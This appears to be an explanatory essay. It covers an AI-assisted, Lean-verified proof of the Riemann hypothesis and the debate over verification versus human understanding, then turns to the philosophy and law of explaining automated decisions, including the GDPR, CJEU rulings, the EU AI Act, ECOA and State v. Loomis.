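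The hypothesis matters because the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the gap between the number of primes up to *x* and a smooth estimate of that number. If the zero has real part *β*, the height of its wave grows roughly like *x*^*β*. At *x* = 1 trillion, this factor is 1 million for *β* = 1/2 but about 16 million for *β* = 0.6, so a zero off the line *β* = 1/2 would make the primes much less regular.

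Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all with real part 1/2. People wanted a proof mainly because they expected it to explain why the hypothesis is true.

### 20 and 21 November

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), and he published no ordinary paper. The work had begun in earnest on 6 October and came together on 15 and 16 November.

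Alpöge chose to start from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to the note, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a sum over primes up to *X* needs a chain of √*X* links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

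He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. He said he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly.

A Lean file can pass and still fail to prove what its author says it proves. The statement at the top may differ subtly from the real problem, or the author may have added an assumption. Lean also lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that the Riemann hypothesis had a statement in Lean with "sorry" where the proof should be.

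Mathematicians therefore had to do more than run the code. On 21 November the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their declaration of "full confidence". They had used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a wrong argument. Using several helps because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another written in a different language, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

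Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files and confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. The only assumptions he found were the three axioms that Lean users normally accept. One checker verified the proof in about 28 minutes and another in a little over three. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

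Tymoczko might have called this "Simon says" again, although anyone can run the checkers and nobody could inspect Simon's reasoning. People must still check the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms for themselves, but these are short. Mathematicians who rely on the result are reliabilists in practice, and they have better evidence than any hospital has for a diagnostic model.

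Some mathematicians began to rely on the proof almost at once. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a number theory paper from the same month, cites the Lean file and its theorems by name, where it would normally cite the pages of an article.

### From 17 million lines to six pages

The length of the code made the proof look harder for people to understand than it was. Shortly before, Claude had completed a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. *Calabi-Yau at 50* puts the Lean version at some 14 million lines, though specialists had understood the proof for three decades. Lean code can be very long even when people understand the argument well, because it has to include many steps that a mathematician would skip.

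Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb told the Croatian site srednja.hr that at least ten explanations of the Riemann proof's basic ideas appeared in the first 24 hours, but that they covered only the top 15 to 20% of the proof. The hard part was the construction of one very complicated object, the "theta tower". His team had several dozen AI agents work on it for four days, and mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep the agents from getting lost.

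On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, a cut of 99.6% according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. They also released a longer version, of about 300,000 lines, that is easier to read, so the 99.6% does not measure how much closer people came to understanding the proof.

Rubinstein then explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One of its central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. In a much simpler example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. The proof uses elliptic curves and theta functions to construct objects that are highly divisible but not zero, so they cannot be too small. If the primes strayed too far from their expected distribution, the objects would be smaller than this allows. A longer chain of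 theta lifts sharpens the conflict but also adds errors. The best compromise is a length of about √*X*, which leads to the 1/2 in the hypothesis.

Much longer accounts followed, including one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several others, including a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that identifies exactly which steps are taken on trust.

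On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, reduced the top level of the argument to six pages. According to MeteoWeb (2026), her note concerns a weighted average over certain primes, sampled only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). She proves that if this average always stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a zero with the wrong real part would make the average swing above the limit. This part uses only results that mathematicians knew before 20 November. But Holtz does not prove that the average stays below the limit, which is the hardest part of the whole argument. She relies on the Lean proof for that.

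AI did a large share of this work too:

| Account | Length | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Sernau and colleagues, shortened proof | about 76,000 lines of Lean | Claude worked on it with the team |
| Rubinstein, full guide | 265 pages | Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote it at his direction |
| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | A significant part |
| Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | A significant part |
| Adriazola | 73 pages | Claude drafted it under his direction |
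| Holtz | 6 pages | ChatGPT helped to write it |

Lean checks only the formal code, so an AI-written explanation in English can misdescribe a correct proof. Root.cz noted at the end of November that no independent person had fully reviewed the two longest accounts. Naskręcki reduced the risk by building an interactive map that links the argument to the Lean code line by line, so readers can look up the formal step behind any passage they doubt.

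### What mathematicians say they understand

McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading user of Lean, as saying on 24 November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

By early December Slijepčević was more confident, saying that mathematicians had accepted the proof as correct and already understood its key elements well. He said a professional could now read and check the whole argument without a machine, though this would probably take several years. His team built the software behind one of the accounts, so his assessment may be generous. Holtz relied on Lean for the hardest step, which suggests that even specialists still understand the details only partly. Slijepčević agrees that nobody has the proof mathematicians really want, a short one that shows clearly why the result is true.

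Before this situation arose, interviewers asked mathematicians how people would feel about a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the answers. Jordan Ellenberg said that an enormous Lean proof that nobody could read would not be a proof for him. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought it would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, since researchers could divide it up and study the parts.

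Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said people may fail to understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for anyone to understand in a lifetime. The first kind of failure may be temporary. A proof of the second kind, he said, would make people surer of something they already believed but change little else. The events after 20 November suggest that the trouble with the Riemann proof was mostly bad explanation. Alpöge said that his code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first.

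The four-colour theorem is a reason not to generalise from this. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in the same interviews that nobody has yet found a conceptually clear proof of it, half a century after Appel and Haken proved it. People have understood the strategy of the proof all along, but they still lack a reason why the theorem is true that doesn't depend on a long list of cases.

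### Whether Alpöge should have waited

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing anything, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

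Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge in a blog post that Hindustan Times quotes. He borrowed Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, and wrote that Alpöge had found the volume with the proof but had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense. Calegari agreed that a proof and an understanding of it had become "two quite different things". He tells his students that understanding is the goal, and he wrote of the proof, "Now the work on RH can begin."

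On the day of the release, James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the result was correct. His only caveat was that people had to make sure the code proved the intended statement. But he also said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." He thought the proof might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understood it.

Tao had set out a general argument for this attitude three months earlier in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. He starts from the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible. On its own, this goal rewards wrong proofs, so he adds that someone must verify them. Even a correct proof may be one that nobody understands, so someone must also explain it clearly. Other mathematicians must then digest it and use it in their own work,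 and finally the result should enter the standard theory of the field, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

In the past, mathematicians could simply aim to solve problems, because doing so usually achieved their other goals too. Someone who solved a hard problem had to develop a technique, which other people learned and put into textbooks, so being first was a fair measure of a contribution. Tao applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If AI companies compete for first proofs, proofs may pile up faster than anyone can explain them. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and fitting results into a theory.

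His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert talk on it. He says a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete on 20 November.

Anthropic had been more careful a few months earlier with a smaller result that Claude found about the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work to understand it while Claude and another employee produced the Lean version.

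The main argument against waiting is that the early release seems to have helped mathematicians understand the proof sooner. Teams in several countries began reading it at once, and fewer people could have studied it if it had stayed inside Anthropic. Alpöge also said openly what he did not understand, so he misled nobody about that.

Granville and Tao's argument about attribution is stronger. When the Zagreb team worked through the proof, they found that key steps used results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names did not appear in the code. An author who had understood those steps could have credited both mathematicians from the start.

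The problem's fame also contributed a lot to the speed. Dozens of people will drop their work to read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, far more than would for an ordinary theorem. Understanding AI reported that OpenAI had released 706 results at once in October. Tao mentions dozens of AI-generated proofs on a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them. His rule would help more with such proofs, because their authors may be the only people with any reason to understand them.

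AI could also explain those proofs, though Tao finds its record mixed. In his experience, it often dwells on trivial steps and hurries through the interesting ones. He also worries about prose that is too smooth. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves signs, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down. An account that makes every step look equally easy may be hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read.

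### A rival proof by a human author

Also on 20 November, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished rival proof, a 940-page draft he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. He said that it was not ready to circulate. The New York Times reported that Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered it credible and without major gaps, in a passage reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

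About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the draft assumes what it is supposed to prove.

Masullo's draft had a human author who could explain his ideas, and an expert had judged it favourably, but it did not prove the theorem. Alpöge's code proved it before anyone could explain how. Human understanding is therefore a poor substitute for checking, at least in arguments of this length, even if understanding is what mathematicians ultimately want most.

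### Fields without a checker

For nearly two weeks after the release, everyone who tried to explain the Riemann proof knew that the theorem was true and that every step they needed was somewhere in the code. An AI-written explanation might be wrong, but a reader could check it against a proof that several programs had verified.

Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean. Lean can check a proof because people can write a mathematical statement completely in code and derive it from axioms. "This patient has diabetic eye disease" does not follow from any axioms, so a hospital can only test how often its network is likely to be wrong about similar patients. Those results may not hold for a different population, whereas the Lean proof holds for all of the infinitely many zeros.

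Predictions about people's behaviour are harder still to check. If a program predicts that a defendant will commit another offence, a court may have to wait two years to find out whether it was right. If a judge keeps him in prison because of the prediction, nobody will find out what he would have done.

AI can also write explanations of a diagnosis or a risk score, and these may be as readable as the accounts of the Riemann proof. But the reader has no certified argument to compare them with, so someone has to test them on new cases, as the eye researchers did with their guesses about men's and women's retinas.

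## Who answers for a decision that nobody can explain?

When a bank's neural network rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know the reason, challenge the decision, be sure that someone checks the network, or get compensation for a mistake. People call all of these "accountability", but a bank could provide one without the others. Philosophers have mostly asked whether the applicant has a right to the reason and whether anyone is to blame when the network is wrong. Courts and legislators have had to answer parts of both questions before philosophers agreed on them.

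### The case for a right to explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero, Josef K., never learns what he has done wrong and so can neither defend himself nor adapt his behaviour to the rules. Algorithms can put people in a similar position. In 2009 Washington, D.C. brought in a complex, proprietary model to evaluate teachers, in an effort to improve its schools. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to tell them why.

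Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to influence the rules, plan one's life around them and get mistakes corrected. This matters most where people cannot realistically avoid an institution, as with courts, welfare offices and the main sources of credit and work.

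Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness is not as good as an explanation. Behm applied for a number of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. An applicant without a lawyer in the family would probably not have known what to do with that score, and would have needed to hear why the employer thought the test was relevant.

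Vredenburgh asks decision-makers to state the general rule and the reasons for it, not every step of a computation. Experts, much like welfare caseworkers, would help people use this information free of charge. Her best example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a casual worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the program would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly claimed benefits, and send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without seeing how the program had handled their own files.

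The example is favourable because the faulty rule was a single line of arithmetic. A bank that uses a neural network may have no short rule to publish. Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler model that imitates the network, but such a model can misrepresent how the network reaches its decisions. She accepts that some procedures will allow only rough explanations, and thinks these may be enough when an institution distributes benefits. When the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She treats credit as an entitlement, so lenders would face the stricter standard.

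### Whether good outcomes and appeals would be enough

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give people the kind of explanation they want. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she has no long history of borrowing. This may be true, and it tells her what to change, but it doesn't tell her why the bank considers borrowing history. The bank might use it because it shows how people handle debt, or because it goes with being rich, which would be a much worse reason. She needs to know which it was to judge whether the refusal was fair. Taylor thinks it makes little more sense to ask a network for its reasons than to ask a cloud why it rained. She recommends judging such systems by their results. If a lender's system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to object, however the system works.

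The comparison with the cloud leaves out the people at the bank. They chose the data, set the cut-off and decided to use the network, and they can have reasons for those choices. Taylor accepts this but says that institutions usually keep such reasons hidden too. They often do, but a legislature can forbid that secrecy.

Other critics accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but deny that this establishes a right to them. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases the supposed right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want from it. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and someone can check it. Insisting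 on such explanations would make decisions less accurate where nobody can fix the criteria in advance, as perhaps in choosing a designer for a new kind of product. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular cases.

A system's overall accuracy does not help someone who received a wrong decision. If a new system cuts a bank's error rate from 6% to 4% on 10,000 applications, it prevents 200 mistakes but still leaves 400 to correct. The bank could leave the first decision unexplained and let applicants appeal to an employee who reviews each case afresh, which would catch some errors. But applicants would have to decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble and what to put in it, and Vredenburgh points out that an appeals process does little for someone who cannot tell whether she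 should appeal.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, answers the critics by arguing that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because banks and hospitals usually have a person make the final decision. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with it and 55.5% without it, largely because when they disagreed with the system, they kept their first answer 72% of the time. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

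These studies show that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation tools have hardly helped. He makes the more modest proposal that people should be able to explain the decision, which may be possible even if the system is opaque. A loan officer might use a network to pick out payslips that look forged, examine them herself, and then decide on grounds she can state. A network that recommends "refuse" and leaves her to agree or disagree would not meet this condition.

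### The responsibility gap

Sometimes the question is who is to blame. The philosopher Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that for some machines the answer may be nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their own rules while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do in a given case.
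3. Neither therefore has enough control over such a machine's particular actions.
4. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

He adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. The result is a **responsibility gap**, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since the sale. For Matthias, the fact that 97% of lifts run close to their best possible performance does not settle who should answer for the executive's wait, because it guarantees nothing about any one lift.

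A common reply is that the people who put such a machine to use had control when they did so. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to an example from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person. The commander could have left it switched off. He also knew that it would act on its own, so he could foresee that it might make mistakes, even if he could not foresee this one. On this view, he is to blame for taking the risk. Wood and Rebera note that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if its users can foresee that the unpredictability is likely to be dangerous.

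Matthias partly anticipated this, granting in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual did not warn of the dangers. He sets the point aside partly because there may have been no safer kind to sell. That defence is weak for a bank, which could often have used a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy, and could at least have measured the loss. A bank can also freeze its network between updates, so the second premise fits a loan decision less well than it fits the lift.

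A bank might test its network thoroughly, watch it closely and still wrong somebody in a way that no one could reasonably have anticipated. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, but this also happens without learning machines. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. Even when nobody is to blame, the law can make a company pay for the harm it caused. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is.

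Often several people could answer for a decision, and each can blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, lists unclear laws and opaque systems among the causes. It also warns that users who think of a system as an agent may shift responsibility onto it, even though it cannot bear responsibility. A law that names in advance who must answer would solve much of this problem, even if nobody ever understood the system.

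### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A separate article entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble.

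Credit agencies could argue that they weren't responsible for a decision because they only calculated a score, and the bank or phone company decided what to do with it. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely ruled out this argument in 2023. In a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it.

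*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) explains what people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

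CK won in October 2019, but the agency disclosed nothing further and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court then appointed an expert to work out what the agency should tell her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to supply scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

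The CJEU confirmed that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's approach. Its test has these main parts:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to the person's data to reach the result.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let the person see which of her data the company used.
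- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- Complexity does not excuse the company from explaining.

The court added that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret, as an Austrian provision did.

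This test is sensible because it starts from what the person needs to contest the decision. It also means that a neural network is not automatically unlawful, since the company can rerun it with one fact changed and report the result. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* argues that after-the-fact explanations are too unreliable for overturning unfair decisions, so the right to explanation is workable only with interpretable models. That worry is fair for methods that approximate a network, but it applies much less to a rerun, which uses the network itself. A rerun still cannot show that the network's criteria were good.

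Streppel, in *Beyond the black box* (2025), objects that a right to explanation mainly addresses complexity and does little about corporate secrecy or the public's lack of technical knowledge. CK's case suggests that the right can do something about secrecy, but Streppel seems correct about technical knowledge, since even the Austrian court needed an expert. The remedy can also be slow. CK, whose dispute was over a €10 phone contract, was still waiting for her explanation more than five years after winning the right to it.

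Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. A person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems for judging creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 does not require the decision to be *solely* automated, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and it is doubtful how much use people can make of the right before then.

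### Credit and sentencing in the United States

The United States has no general right of this kind, but it has had one for credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and failing to reach the lender's minimum score does not count as one. However, the lender only has to name the factors, such as "length of residence", and need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. Taylor's mortgage applicant would therefore learn that her loan history mattered, but not why.

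In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance that lenders must give specific reasons even when their own model is too complicated to understand. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, which make no exception for complex models.

American courts have asked for less in criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, mentioning that COMPAS, the proprietary risk score, rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company would not reveal how it calculated the score, so he could not challenge its accuracy.

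The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records about him that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it held that judges may not let COMPAS determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that contain a score to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about how it scores minority offenders.

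COMPAS is no more accurate than a list of three rules, so the court gained no accuracy by tolerating its secrecy. The warnings may not help much either. Unlike the warning in the apartment experiments, they are general, so a judge cannot tell from them whether a particular defendant's score is too high.

### One refused loan

Suppose the bank's network estimates a 14% chance that an applicant will fail to repay her loan, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. The bank's records show two missed payments, but one of them belongs to another woman with the same name.

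The applicant first needs to see the data so that she can spot the error and have the bank correct it, which requires no understanding of the network. Next she needs to know what would have changed the result. The bank runs the network again with one missed payment and gets 9%, so she was refused because of the error. It might also find that, with both missed payments left in, a postcode on the other side of town would have lowered the estimate to 9.5%. "You would have got the loan with one missed payment fewer" is true and useful, and may well satisfy the European test, but it leaves out the postcode, which she might have much more reason to object to.

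The bank's auditor has to find out whether postcodes distort the network's estimates in general. The bank's ordinary records show only whether the people it accepted repaid, so the auditor has the bank approve a random sample of applicants who the network estimates have about an 11% risk of not repaying, just over the limit. If 200 of them live in the applicant's part of town, about 22 should fail to repay. If only 10 do, the network is probably overestimating the risk there, since chance alone would produce a number that low less than 1% of the time. The auditor can establish this without looking inside the network. A readable model would have shown the weight on postcodes from the start, but the auditor would still need repayment data to tell whether the weight was right.

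A court has to establish which version of the network the bank used, which data went in, what tests the bank had done, and who approved the 10% limit. If postcode stands in for race, the court also has to decide whether the refusal was unlawful discrimination. A bank that has retrained its network without keeping a copy of the old version cannot rerun the decision. That would be a failure of record-keeping, which could also happen with a readable model.

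| What someone needs to know | Reliability record | Readable model | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant: what would have changed the result? | No | Yes | Sometimes, but a rerun is safer |
| Applicant: was that a good reason? | Partly, if it shows whether the factor predicts repayment | No, but she can see what to dispute | No, and it may name the wrong factor |
| Auditor: is the network right often enough, for every group? | Yes, for the groups tested | No | No |
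| Auditor: what should the next test look for? | Only if errors already show a pattern | Often | Sometimes |
| Court: which version and data produced the refusal? | No | No | No |
| Court: did the bank take enough care? | Partly | Partly, by showing what the bank could have noticed | Rarely |

None of the three can answer the court's question about versions and data. Answering it requires logs and stored copies, which the bank can keep for any model, however opaque.

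Opacity can still make it hard to win compensation, because the injured person may have to prove that a defect in the system caused the harm. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets a court presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer then has to show otherwise. This could help a patient injured by a diagnostic network but not the loan applicant, because the directive covers injury and damage to property or data, not the loss of a loan. She would have to rely on data protection law, which allows claims for compensation, or on discrimination law.

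She cannot learn from a rerun, test or log whether a bank should refuse people because of where they live. Someone at the bank has to defend that choice to her or to a court, and if nobody will, the bank should stop using the postcode.
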